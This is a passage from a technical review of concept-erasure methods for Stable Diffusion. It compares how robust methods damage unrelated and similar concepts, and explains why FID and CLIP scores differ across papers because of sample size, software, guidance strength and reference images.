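*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tested ESD on everyday objects. Erasing them improved FID from 42.85 to 34.81 but lowered a classifier's accuracy on the objects most similar to the erased one from 94.5% to 74.6%. The FID compared images generated from the benchmark's own prompts with COCO photographs, so it isn't quite the usual test. ESD doesn't use adversarial training, so the result shows a weakness of FID but not how much damage robust erasure does.

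### Damage to unrelated objects

The clearest evidence against a robust method is in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025). Lu, Kriplani and colleagues erased 13 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time: ten objects, such as a church, a French horn and a tench, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. After each erasure, they generated ten images of each of the other 12 concepts.

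Two of their seven methods, STEREO and RECE, come from the literature on robust erasure. Two others, gradient ascent and the task-vector method, are blunter. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse on 500 images of the concept. The task-vector method trains the model to draw the concept better, then moves the weights in the opposite direction. The columns for the two attacks show how often a classifier found the erased concept.

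| Method | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Other concepts recognised | CLIP score, other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2% | 26.8% | 75.0% | 31.2 |
| RECE | 58.2% | 7.2% | 71.7% | 30.5 |
| ESD-x | 65.9% | 21.0% | 71.3% | 30.8 |
| ESD-u | 31.8% | 16.6% | 70.4% | 30.7 |
| Task vectors | 6.2% | 10.3% | 60.4% | 29.4 |
| STEREO | 6.3% | 3.7% | 52.8% | 29.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 52.2% | 28.8 |

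The classifier recognised 78% of the base model's images in another part of the study, so STEREO and gradient ascent lose roughly a third of what the base model could generate.

At least against textual inversion, the more robust methods did more damage here, and ranking the methods by robustness or by damage gives nearly the same order. RECE is an exception under UnlearnDiffAtk. It resists that attack about as well as gradient ascent does but scores almost 20 points higher on preserving other concepts.

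Adversarial training may not be what causes the damage. Gradient ascent and task vectors use no adversarial prompts, yet they are about as robust as STEREO and also damage other concepts. Lu and colleagues suggest that such methods destroy the model's ability to draw the concept, whereas ESD and UCE mostly steer the model away from it. On that account, the damage depends on how thoroughly a method removes the concept, regardless of the technique it uses.

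STEREO doesn't fit neatly into either group because it did about as much damage as gradient ascent but removed the concept less completely. When the base model ran the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model ran the rest, the erased concept appeared in 21.2% of STEREO's images but only 3.2% of gradient ascent's.

This damage is far greater than STEREO's COCO scores would suggest. In Srivatsan and colleagues' own test, erasing tench lowered the CLIP score by only 2.4%. Averaging alone can't explain the difference, because a French horn is unrelated to a fish. The CLIP score itself is probably part of the explanation. In the table above, STEREO's CLIP score on the other concepts is 7% lower than UCE's, while its classifier accuracy is 30% lower. A picture can apparently get a fairly good CLIP score without containing a recognisable object. The two groups may also have trained STEREO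 differently.

Ten images per concept are enough for an overall average but too few to tell which concepts were damaged. Several members of the team also helped develop ESD, UCE or the task-vector method, so the comparison isn't entirely independent.

### Look-alikes, pairs and painters

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, introduced EraseBench, which tests neighbours instead of arbitrary objects. A language model and existing taxonomies supplied more than 100 concepts, and people removed those that the base model struggled to draw. The neighbours include:

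- look-alikes, such as a lynx when the erased concept is "cat";
- painters with similar styles, such as Cézanne for Van Gogh;
- members of the same category, such as a guppy for a goldfish;
- things that people often name in pairs, such as a key for a lock.

Each concept has at least ten prompts, with ten images per prompt, and CLIP classifies the images. Two of the five methods, Receler and AdvUnlearn, are robust. The table shows how often CLIP recognised the subject. The "erased objects" results come from the look-alike test.

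| Model | Erased objects | Look-alikes | Similar painters | Paired objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.5% | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |

The robust methods do no more damage to look-alikes than ESD or MACE, given margins of about four to six points, but they clearly do more damage to painters. Receler also reduces accuracy on neighbours from the same category from 92.1% to 36.7%, while AdvUnlearn leaves it at 60.1% and MACE at 66.9%.

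Amara and colleagues didn't run optimised attacks, so their results can't link damage to attack success rate. They did test paraphrases, and both robust methods kept the erased concept out of the resulting images better than ESD did.

The averages also conceal a good deal of variation:

| Erased concept | Retained concept | Base | ESD | UCE | MACE | Receler | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
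| Cat | Lynx | 94% | 75% | 69% | 69% | 12% | 74% |
| Cat | Tiger | 100% | 94% | 90% | 86% | 27% | 99% |
| Goldfish | Clownfish | 100% | 97% | 100% | 96% | 19% | 95% |
| Ukulele | Acoustic guitar | 96% | 43% | 78% | 47% | 21% | 33% |
| Cup | Saucer | 87% | 79% | 80% | 74% | 80% | 68% |
| Cat | House | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After Receler erases cats from a model, the model can hardly generate a lynx, but it still generates houses and hot air balloons as well as before. A COCO average would miss this pattern. The pattern makes sense if Receler's erasers respond to how things look, since a lynx looks a lot like a cat.

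AdvUnlearn is harder to characterise because it preserves tigers and clownfish better than Receler does but loses most acoustic guitars. Its retain set, drawn from COCO, may protect some related concepts by naming them, though COCO has no class for tigers or clownfish. With "cat" erased, it still drew a recognisable kitten 87% of the time, so some of its good retention in that case accompanies incomplete erasure. Training took about 1.1 hours on an A100, so Amara and colleagues may have used the fast variant.

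The other measures also gave mixed results. One score was based on questions a language model asked about what each image contained. For prompts about retained concepts, it fell from 77.6 to 74.3 with UCE, 68.6 with AdvUnlearn and 67.9 with MACE. In a small study of AdvUnlearn, most of the nine participants preferred the base model's images for both quality and match to the prompt. A separate group showed a similar preference for the base model over UCE, which is not adversarially trained.

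EraseBench doesn't include STEREO, but Wang and colleagues tested how it affects concepts related to the erased one. After "horse" was erased, an ESD model could still draw donkeys, but it also still drew horses in response to indirect prompts. STEREO prevented the horses but also ruined images of donkeys. Wang and colleagues' preservation score for STEREO, which falls as damage grows, was 31.96 when "castle" was erased and 1.81 when "dog" was erased. Dogs overlap far more with related concepts than castles do. So STEREO probably harms related concepts more than ESD does, by an amount that depends heavily on the erased concept.

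*The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens* (2025) describes SubDefense, a defence tested on an ESD model with Van Gogh erased. At the stronger of two settings, CLIP alignment fell by 1.193 for Van Gogh, 0.541 for Picasso and 0.385 for Monet, but rose by 0.257 for Rembrandt and 0.154 for Cézanne. It fell by 0.120 for generic painting prompts. The added defence seems to do little further harm, though these figures exclude any damage ESD had already done. The gains and losses for individual painters would also partly cancel in an average.

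### Variants of everyday objects

Two benchmarks that use almost the same objects give very different estimates of the damage. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces the SEE benchmark, which uses 79 COCO objects and leaves out people. Each object has 64 prompts that combine sizes, colours and materials, such as "small red wooden car", for a total of 5,056 prompts with four images each. Erasing "car" should remove every variant of a car and leave everything else intact.

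EMMA uses the same 79 objects, along with 50 celebrities, 40 art styles, seven kinds of unsafe content and 30 brand logos. It scores methods on erasure, retention, efficiency, image quality and social bias. For each erased object, Wei and colleagues tested 15 random objects and the five objects most similar to the erased one, with 30 images per prompt.

| Method | SEE, erased | SEE, retained | EMMA, random objects | EMMA, similar objects |
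|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 92.7% | 92.2% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% | 93.4% | 86.0% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% | 91.6% | 79.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% | Not tested | Not tested |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% | 87.8% | 74.6% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% | Not tested | Not tested |

On the SEE benchmark, the more robust methods, RECE and AdvUnlearn, did not do more damage to other concepts. They erased their targets most thoroughly, yet RECE retained more of the other concepts than every method except UCE, and AdvUnlearn's retention was within about a point of MACE's and ESD's. The ranking was the same with three visual question-answering models as with CLIP.

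Saha and colleagues also found that retention was worse for concepts closer to the erased one. After erasing "cup", accuracy on wine glasses fell from 91% to 47% with UCE and to 45% with RECE, so the robust method was again only slightly worse.

However, the size of the damage in SEE is hard to believe. Its results imply that erasing one everyday object with UCE makes a third of the others disappear, but in EMMA, UCE retained 93.4% of random objects from the same list. A loss as wide as SEE's should also lower a COCO average, since the captions describe these objects, but UCE's CLIP score barely changed in Gong and colleagues' nudity test. SEE's compositional prompts may be much harder for an erased model, or the groups may have used different settings.

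Saha and colleagues write that their study leaves out fine-tuning methods, yet their tables include AdvUnlearn and ESD, which both use fine-tuning. They repeated the retention test on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 with RECE but not with AdvUnlearn, so their evidence about RECE is stronger than their evidence about AdvUnlearn.

EMMA tests ESD, UCE, MACE, Concept Ablation and Forget-Me-Not, none of which is adversarially trained, so it can't show whether robust methods do more damage. In its results, the gap between random and similar objects is large for ordinary erasure, at 13 points for ESD and 12 for MACE. The gap may be larger or smaller for AdvUnlearn or STEREO.

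### Subclasses and attributes

SEE also tests two side effects that involve the erased concept itself. If a developer erases "vehicle", the model shouldn't draw cars or bicycles either. But for eight of the eleven broad categories, prompts for their subcategories still produced the erased category in roughly 80 to 97% of images. For vehicles, the rate was 93.2% with AdvUnlearn and 95.4% with RECE, about the same as with the other methods. Neither kind of adversarial search seems to have extended erasure from the category's name to its members.

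The other side effect is attribute leakage. Saha and colleagues prompted models for an erased object with an attribute and a retained object without one, such as "a wooden bench and a bird". With "bench" erased, the model may draw a wooden bird. The attribute appeared on the retained object in 35% of the base model's images, 52% of UCE's, 57% of RECE's, 60% of AdvUnlearn's, and about 61% of ESD's and SPM's. The robust methods, RECE and AdvUnlearn, again fall within the range of the non-robust ones.

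A CLIP score may be poor at detecting such mistakes. Wang and colleagues note that text encoders often treat a prompt as a bag of words. An image of a wooden bird would then match "wooden" and "bird" well enough. Asking a vision model whether the bird is wooden should be more reliable.

### The case for COCO averages

COCO averages still detect general collapse well, as they did with the broken versions of EraseDiff and S-GRACE. Anyone choosing between erased models would want to rule out such failures first.

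COCO averages are also familiar and take less work to compute. A typical test uses 10,000 images and doesn't require deciding which concepts count as neighbours, while SEE requires 20,224 images for every model. Since most papers report FID and CLIP score on COCO, a new method can at least go through the same kind of test as older ones.

Captions about thousands of scenes can also reveal widespread damage that nobody anticipated. A test of look-alikes covers only the concepts its designers listed, so it would usually miss a loss like that of the oboes in Bui and colleagues' experiments.

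For a user who only wants ordinary pictures, a small change in a broad average may be a fair summary of the damage. If a model can no longer draw a lynx, that matters a great deal to someone making wildlife pictures and very little to most other people. But COCO captions describe photographs that people took, not pictures that users ask for, so the average doesn't weight concepts by real demand.

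### Measures that would complement them

The most useful addition to COCO averages is probably classifier accuracy on related concepts, reported alongside the base model's accuracy on the same prompts. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) already included tests on similar cat breeds after erasing Grumpy Cat, an internet-famous cat.

Such a test needs enough images for each neighbour. If the true accuracy is $a$ and the model draws $n$ independent images, the standard error is

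$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 16 points with ten images and 5 points with 100. Testing 20 neighbouring concepts with 100 images each would take 2,000 images, a fifth of a typical COCO run. The lowest accuracy among the neighbours is worth reporting alongside the mean, because the mean, like a COCO average, could hide the loss of a single concept such as lynx.

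Choosing the neighbours is harder. Amara and colleagues used a language model and then checked its suggestions by hand. CLIP similarity is quicker, but *CRCE* points out that CLIP scores don't always match what people consider similar. Adding some random objects would help distinguish local damage from the broader damage that Lu and colleagues found with STEREO.

When no good classifier exists for a neighbouring concept, Kernel Inception Distance can compare the base and erased models' images of it. In *Automating Evaluation of Diffusion Model Unlearning with (Vision-) Language Model World Knowledge* (2025), this distance tended to be larger for concepts more similar to the erased "Formula 1 car". It measures change rather than quality, so evaluators need to look at the images when the value is high.

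Researchers could also group the COCO captions by object and report the largest drop in any group. This would need no images beyond those they already generate, but it still wouldn't cover objects missing from COCO, such as lynxes.

Broader test suites also exist. The *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) covers 33 concepts from six perspectives, and no method was best on all six. *Six-CD* (2024) includes a separate retention test on similar concepts, but the ten methods it evaluates include none of the robust ones discussed here. *eval-unlearn* (2026) provides a common framework for running such tests.

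No one has yet tested AdvUnlearn, Receler and STEREO together on the same neighbouring concepts, with each method tuned to the same ASR. Such a test should also include AEGIS and S-GRACE, because none of the four benchmarks includes either.

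## Why one model can get different FID and CLIP scores

Even the base model's scores vary from paper to paper. Zhang and colleagues measured an FID of 16.70 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, while Yin and colleagues measured 14.05. That gap of 2.65 is about as large as the rise in FID when AdvUnlearn erases nudity (2.64). The CLIP score for the same model is 0.159 in one paper, 0.311 in another and 31.34 in a third. Some of this variation comes from different units, and the rest comes from how each paper generates and scores the images.

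### Fewer images give a higher FID

FID compares the mean and covariance of image features, and researchers have to estimate both from a limited number of generated images. One might expect random errors in these estimates to cancel out on average. They don't, because FID squares the difference between the means, so an error in either direction tends to add to the distance. With $\hat m$ for the mean estimated from $N$ generated images, and the other symbols as before,

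$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat m - m_w\rVert_2^2 = \lVert m - m_w\rVert_2^2 + \frac{\operatorname{Tr}(C)}{N}.$$

The last term is estimation error, which shrinks as $N$ grows and is larger for a generator whose images vary more. The covariance part of FID also adds a bias, probably a larger one. The covariance of 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and 10,000 images are little data for estimating them.

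Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, extend the argument to the whole score. They treat FID as a smooth function $G$ of a quantity $I$ that the images only estimate. If the estimate is off by $\xi$, then

$$G(I+\xi) \approx G(I) + \xi\,G'(I) + \tfrac12\,\xi^2\,G''(I).$$

Over many sets of images, $\xi$ averages zero and the middle term disappears. But $\xi^2$ has a positive average, proportional to $1/N$. The expected score is therefore

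$$\mathbb{E}[\text{FID}_N] \approx \text{FID}_\infty + \frac{K}{N},$$

where $\text{FID}_\infty$ is the score with unlimited images and $K$ depends on the generator. When Chong and Forsyth plotted FID against $1/N$, every generator they tried gave a nearly straight line, but the slopes differed widely.

Using the same number of images for every model doesn't remove this problem. In an invented example, model A has a true FID of 15 and a $K$ of 20,000, and model B has a true FID of 16 and a $K$ of 5,000.

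| Images | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17.0 | 16.5 |
| 15,000 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| 30,000 | 15.7 | 16.2 |
| Unlimited | 15.0 | 16.0 |

Model A can have a better true FID than model B but a worse FID when it is estimated from 10,000 images. Chong and Forsyth found such a reversal between two generators with the same architecture that they had trained separately.

Published scores allow a rough estimate of $K$. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) reports scores for a face generator of 8.31 with 10,000 images and 5.30 with 50,000, which imply a $K$ of about 38,000. The scores for a cat generator imply about 52,000. Both estimates include some error because the number of real images also changed. *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* (Khan, 2026) reports scores for a small diffusion model of 24.37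 with 10,000 images and 21.88 with 50,000, which imply a $K$ of about 31,000.

If $K$ is about 35,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, going from 10,000 to 30,000 images should lower its FID by 2.3. The published scores fit this well. Zhang and colleagues got 16.70 with 10,000 images, while scores in papers that used 30,000 captions range from 14.05 to 14.50. The number of images could therefore explain most of the disagreement about the base model's FID.

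The number of images can't explain all of the published scores. By the same estimate, the base model should score about 20 with 5,000 images, but the PARSE paper by Saha and colleagues reports 14.23 on 5,000 captions. Perhaps they generated several images per caption, or other choices offset the six-point difference. *SafeDiffusion-R1* reports 37.35 for its base model on 3,000 prompts, while the estimate is about 25. The formula is less accurate for so few images, but that probably doesn't account for a 12-point difference.

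Chong and Forsyth's remedy is to extrapolate. They compute 15 FIDs from subsets of a pool of 50,000 images, fit a line against $1/N$, and read off its value where $1/N$ is zero. Two scores $F_1$ and $F_2$, from $N_1$ and $N_2$ images, are enough in principle:

$$\text{FID}_\infty \approx \frac{N_2F_2 - N_1F_1}{N_2-N_1}.$$

For model A this gives $(30{,}000\times15.67 - 10{,}000\times17)/20{,}000$, which is 15. An erasure team could do this without generating any more images.

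Reversals are probably rarer among erased models than among unrelated generators. Most erased models still resemble the base model, so their values of $K$ should be similar. Khan compared several ways of sampling from one trained model and found that scores from 10,000 and 50,000 images ranked them consistently (a correlation of 0.99), though the comparison covered only five settings. Erasure can still change $K$, for instance by making images less varied. If $K$ is 35,000, a 10% change shifts FID by 0.35 when it is computed from 10,000 images.

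### Resizing, file formats and Inception weights

Inception-v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels. Stable Diffusion 1.4 normally produces 512 by 512, so the scoring software has to shrink every picture. If part of a picture has vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, halving the width by keeping every second pixel turns that whole area black or white, an error called aliasing. Averaging neighbouring pixels first turns the area grey, which is how the stripes would look from a distance.

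Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that two common FID programs, one for PyTorch and one for TensorFlow, wrongly use a filter of fixed width however much they shrink the image. The Python imaging library PIL uses a wider filter the more it shrinks the image. The three methods produced visibly different versions of the same photograph, and different activations in Inception-v3. Parmar and colleagues released a program, clean-fid, that resizes every image in PIL's way.

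Their face photographs were 1,024 pixels wide and were shrunk by a factor of 3.4, compared with 1.7 for images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Aliasing gets worse as this factor grows, so it should affect erasure scores less than it affected their examples. It could still matter when two models' scores differ by a few tenths of a point.

File formats can also change FID. COCO's photographs are JPEG files, and JPEG compression leaves slight traces. Parmar and colleagues found that generators trained on compressed photographs don't fully reproduce these traces, and that compressing the generated images can improve FID. Two teams could therefore get different FID scores for the same erased model if one saved its images as JPEGs and the other used a lossless format.

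The choice of Inception-v3 weights makes a larger difference, because TensorFlow and PyTorch each supply their own. In tests by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, the face generator scored 5.30 with the TensorFlow weights and 3.69 with the PyTorch ones, and the cat generator scored 8.25 and 6.64. They recommend the original TensorFlow weights for any score that others will compare.

Even with the same software, FID can change when image quality does not. FID uses features from Inception-v3, a network trained to classify ImageNet images, and those features stay close to the ImageNet classes. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues discarded some generated images so that the network's top predicted classes were as frequent as in the real photographs. FID fell by 8 to 11% on five datasets. A version of FID that uses CLIP's features fell by only 0.3 to 2.1%, so the images had hardly improved.

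Ten per cent of the base model's FID of 16.70 is about 1.7 points, which is more than AdvUnlearn adds when it erases Van Gogh or any of the four objects. An erasure method that only changed how often certain things appear could shift FID by a similar amount, in either direction.

ImageNet also has no class for people or faces. On the face generator, FID was most sensitive to areas outside the face, such as a seat belt or a bow tie. Much of the damage that erasing nudity could cause would be to pictures of people, and FID may respond weakly to that damage.

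### Photographs or the base model's images

Most of the FIDs in the earlier sections compare generated images with photographs. Gong and colleagues compared RECE's images with the base model's, which changes both what the FID measures and how large it is.

Suppose each image has a single feature whose spread is the same in every set of images, so that FID is the squared difference between two sets' means. The mean is 0 for the photographs, 4 for the base model's images, 3.5 for one erased model's images and 4.5 for another's.

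| Model | FID from photographs | FID from the base model's images |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16 | 0 |
| First erased model | 12.25 | 0.25 |
| Second erased model | 20.25 | 0.25 |

Erasure changed both models by the same amount, but comparing them with photographs makes the first look better than the base model and the second look much worse.

FID against photographs measures how realistic the images are as a set, while FID against the base model's images measures how much erasure has changed them, including changes that are harmless or even improvements. The comparison with the base model measures more directly whether a model still draws its retained concepts as before. A developer who only wants good pictures may prefer the comparison with photographs.

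FID measured against the base model's images also depends on the random noise from which generation starts. An unchanged model gets an FID of exactly zero if both models use the same noise for each caption, but an FID above zero if the noise is fresh, because of the sample-size bias.

Readers cannot always tell which reference images a paper used for FID. *ScaleErasure* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) erases nudity from Infinity, a generator that predicts an image at successively higher resolutions instead of removing noise. Its main comparison, on 10,000 COCO captions, reports FIDs from 2.91 to 21.59 but none for the base model, which suggests that the base model's images are the reference. If so, the 21.59 for an adapted version of RECE indicates a very large change from the base model. If the reference were photographs, the same score would be unremarkable, since Zhang and colleagues report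 20.95 for an ESD model with churches erased.

The SCORE method's FID of 14.3 is harder to interpret. *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Fu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) defines fidelity as the FID between the erased and original models' outputs, but it doesn't specify the reference for its results, and the table has no row for the base model. If the reference is photographs, the erased model may have lost almost nothing, but if it is the base model's images, the damage is severe.

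### CLIP models, units and prompts

CLIP scores are easy to convert between scales. A mean cosine similarity of 0.311 is 31.1 on the scale that most of the later papers use, and about 0.78 under Hessel and colleagues' definition, which multiplies the cosine by 2.5. AdvUnlearn's drop of 0.021 becomes 2.1 or about 0.053 on those scales.

The choice of CLIP model is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI released CLIP in several sizes, which can give different cosine similarities for the same picture and caption. Zhang and colleagues report a score of 0.311, or 31.1, for Stable Diffusion 1.5, while Ahn and Jung report 26.46. Both used 10,000 COCO captions, and multiplying by 100 or 2.5 doesn't convert one score into the other, so they most likely used different CLIP models.

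Measuring the CLIP score as a percentage drop from the base model doesn't make results comparable across papers either. AdvUnlearn loses 6.8% in Zhang and colleagues' nudity test and 10.0% in Ahn and Jung's. The ranking of methods can also change. AdvUnlearn scores slightly higher than SalUn in Zhang and colleagues' test (0.290 against 0.287) but lower in Ahn and Jung's (23.82 against 24.78).

The CLIP model may not be the only cause. Saha and colleagues' base score of 31.36 is typical, which suggests they used the usual CLIP model, but they also measured a 10.0% loss for AdvUnlearn. The groups may have trained AdvUnlearn differently or used different released weights.

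CLIP scores also depend on the prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores about 31.3 on COCO captions, but in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* it scores about 32.5 on the flower test and 35.0 on the dog test. An erased model that scores 34 on the dog prompts has therefore lost about a point of prompt fidelity, even though 34 would be a high score on COCO. This makes a CLIP score hard to interpret without the base model's score on the same prompts.

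### Sampler steps, guidance and base version

The number of sampling steps a diffusion model uses affects the quality of its images. Khan measured this with small models trained on CIFAR-10, using 50,000 images for each of the first model's scores. With DDIM, a common sampler that adds no fresh noise between steps, that model had an FID of 38.97 with 10 steps, 21.88 with 25, 17.33 with 50 and 15.28 with 100. A sampler that adds noise at each step gave an FID of 29.40 with 25 steps, 7.5 points worse than DDIM.

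More sampling steps don't always improve FID. Khan's flow-matching model scored 39.69 with 25 steps and a worse 42.27 with 100. This model generates small images without prompts, so its scores probably don't carry over to Stable Diffusion, but they show that two papers could report FIDs several points apart for the same weights if one used fewer steps.

Guidance strength, the $\alpha$ in classifier-free guidance, can affect an erased model more than the base model. Suppose erasure changes the noise prediction for a harmless prompt by $d$ and the prediction for the empty prompt by $e$. The guided prediction then changes by

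$$\alpha\,d - (\alpha-1)\,e.$$

If erasure changes the model's prediction for a prompt but not for the empty prompt, guidance multiplies that change by $\alpha$ at every step. A common setting for Stable Diffusion is $\alpha = 7.5$. If erasure shifts both predictions by the same amount, the guided prediction shifts only by that amount. A method that disturbs prompts but not the empty prompt could therefore look better in a test with weak guidance.

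Stronger guidance usually raises the CLIP score because it pushes the image towards the prompt. It also tends to make images less varied, which can worsen FID. If a team generated the base model's images at one guidance strength and the erased model's at another, the difference in scores would combine these effects with the damage from erasure.

The choice of base model affects the scores less when the models are closely related. Zhang and colleagues measured FIDs of 16.70 for version 1.4 and 16.86 for version 1.5, and a CLIP score of 0.311 for both. The customised models differ more. DreamShaper has an FID of 23.01 before any erasure, worse than AdvUnlearn's 19.34 on version 1.4, but its CLIP score is 0.312. It seems to follow prompts as well as version 1.4 does but to produce images that resemble COCO's photographs less.

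Comparing final scores across versions of the base model can mislead. Li and colleagues' nudity-erased AEGIS model has a lower FID on version 2.1 than on version 1.4, but only because the newer base model had a lower FID to begin with.

### The smallest difference worth reading

Two evaluations of the same model with the same settings give slightly different FIDs because the randomly generated images differ. Khan puts the standard deviation of this noise at about 0.3 to 0.5 with 10,000 images, a range taken from an earlier paper on sampling. But Kynkäänniemi and colleagues scored each of their generators ten times and measured only 0.06.

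If each score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,\sigma$. A common rule is to trust only differences at least twice that large. With $\sigma = 0.4$ the threshold is 1.1, and with $\sigma = 0.06$ it is 0.17. Neither estimate of $\sigma$ comes from Stable Diffusion on COCO captions, so the right threshold for erasure papers may lie outside this range.

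I find the lower estimate of random noise more convincing because it is a direct measurement. But small differences can have other sources too. A modest change in $K$ can shift FID by a few tenths, as can a change in how often certain objects appear. Training the same method twice would also produce two different models, and scoring one model repeatedly doesn't capture that variation.

When comparing two models from the same paper, with 10,000 images each, I would ignore an FID difference below about 0.5 and treat anything up to about 1 as weak evidence. With 30,000 images, the random part of the difference shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt3$, so the threshold from Khan's range would fall from 1.1 to about 0.65. Using the same captions and starting noise for both models should shrink the random part further, because the two scores then share some of their random error.

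Several erased models have a better FID than the base model's 16.70, but none of these scores is good evidence that erasure improved the model. After erasing Van Gogh, UCE has an FID of 16.31, Forget-Me-Not 16.59 and SPM 16.65. After erasing churches, Forget-Me-Not has 16.49. The largest improvement, 0.39, is well within the noise on Khan's range. On the lower estimate of the noise, it would be a real shift of about 4.6 standard deviations, but the shift may be in the mix of pictures instead of their quality.

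The same threshold makes some of the reported losses in image quality uncertain. AdvUnlearn's FID increase of 0.26 when erasing Van Gogh is too small to count as damage, and its four retain sets for nudity score within half a point of one another, too close for FID to rank them. The increase of 0.73 when AEGIS erases nudity from version 1.4 is weak evidence that erasure lowers image quality. AdvUnlearn's increases of 1.36 for churches and 2.64 for nudity are large enough to take seriously.

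Random noise is less of a problem for the average CLIP score. Assuming the scores of individual images have a standard deviation of 0.03, the average over 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.0003. AdvUnlearn's drop of 0.021 would be about 50 times the standard error of the difference between two such averages, and even a drop of 0.003 would be unlikely to be chance.

### What the robust-erasure papers specify

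The table lists the utility tests behind the main results. "Inferred" means that the base model's FID is at the level expected for a comparison with photographs. The last column lists known gaps and contradictions, but an empty cell doesn't mean the description is complete.

| Method | Stable Diffusion version | COCO captions | FID reference | Base FID | Base CLIP score | Gaps and contradictions |
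|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 1.4 | 10,000 | Photographs | 16.70 | 0.311 | Evaluation setup omits CLIP model, sampler steps, guidance strength and FID software |
| AEGIS | 1.4 and 2.1 | 10,000 | Photographs (inferred) | 16.70 and 16.15 | 0.311 and 0.315 | |
| Receler | 1.4 | 30,000 | Photographs (inferred) | 14.27 | 31.32 | |
| STEREO | 1.4 | Unstated in main text | Photographs (inferred) | 14.13 | 31.33 | Main text omits the captions and the number of images |
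| S-GRACE | 1.4 | 30,000 | Photographs (inferred) | 14.05 | 31.34 | |
| RECE | 1.4 | 30,000 | Base model's images | – | 31.33 | |
| PARSE | 1.4 | 5,000 | Photographs (inferred) | 14.23 | 31.36 | Text describes the reference as the unedited model |
| DES | 1.5 | 10,000 | Photographs (inferred) | 16.57 | 26.46 | |
| SCORE | 1.5 | Unstated | Unstated | Not reported | Not reported | Also omits the prompts, number of images and CLIP model |

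The base scores can help fill in some missing evaluation details. STEREO's base FID of 14.13 suggests that it used about 30,000 images. Receler, STEREO, S-GRACE, RECE and PARSE all have base CLIP scores near 31.3, which suggests that they used the same CLIP model or models that give very similar scores. SCORE has no base row, so it can't be checked this way.

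## Whether results from different papers form one trade-off curve

The ASR and FID results published in different papers don't support a single trade-off curve between robustness and image quality. FID depends on the number of images and other test settings, ASR depends on the attack, and most methods contribute only one point. Measuring a trade-off curve requires varying the strength of one method while keeping everything else fixed.

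### One method at several strengths

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, describe a method whose strength is a single number. They fine-tune the base model to draw the unwanted concept and call the resulting change in the weights, $\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_0$, a task vector. The erased model has the weights

$$\theta = \theta_0 - \alpha\tau.$$

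At $\alpha = 0$ this is the base model, and a larger $\alpha$ makes it worse at drawing the concept. Each value of $\alpha$ gives a model with its own ASR and FID, and plotting these pairs of scores gives a curve. The models all come from the same training run, so their scores can differ only because of $\alpha$ or noise in the tests.

For a small edit, the prediction for a retained prompt changes by about $-\alpha J\tau$, where $J$ is again the derivative of the prediction with respect to the weights. The squared change, $\alpha^2\lVert J\tau\rVert^2$, quadruples when $\alpha$ doubles. The first steps away from the base model should therefore do little damage and later steps should do more, although the approximation fails once the edit is large.

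A value of $\alpha$ that suppresses the concept's plain name may be too small to stop an adversarial prompt. Pham and colleagues therefore choose $\alpha$ using many different embeddings that each make the model draw the concept, which they find with Diverse Inversion. If they had tested only the plain name, they might have chosen a smaller $\alpha$ and published a model with better utility and a higher ASR, putting the same erasure method at a different point on the plot.

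This makes single points hard to compare. Take two invented methods, each at three strengths:

| Strength | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | ASR 10%, FID 22 | ASR 10%, FID 25 |
| Medium | ASR 20%, FID 19 | ASR 20%, FID 21 |
| Mild | ASR 40%, FID 17.5 | ASR 40%, FID 18 |

Method A has the better FID at every ASR. But suppose A's developers publish only the strong version and B's developers publish only the mild one. Readers then see one model with an ASR of 10% and an FID of 22, and another with an ASR of 40% and an FID of 18, which looks like a choice between robustness and image quality. A line between those two points would also put the FID at 20.7 for an ASR of 20%, where A reaches 19.

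AdvUnlearn's results for different values of $\gamma$ and ESD's for three values of $\eta$ each form a short trade-off curve. AEGIS tests eight values of $\mu$, from 0.01 to 100, but at most five should be distinct settings. The parameter $\mu$ is the step size for updating $\omega$, the strength of the gradient correction. Since $\omega$ has to stay between 0 and 1, any step of 1 or more switches it between those two values. The settings 1, 5, 10 and 100 should therefore produce the same model apart from random noise.

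The paper's description of its results is also contradictory. It says that ASR falls as $\mu$ rises and that this indicates weaker robustness, but a lower ASR means stronger robustness. It also reports that FID improves as $\mu$ rises, so if ASR fell, the sweep would show no trade-off.

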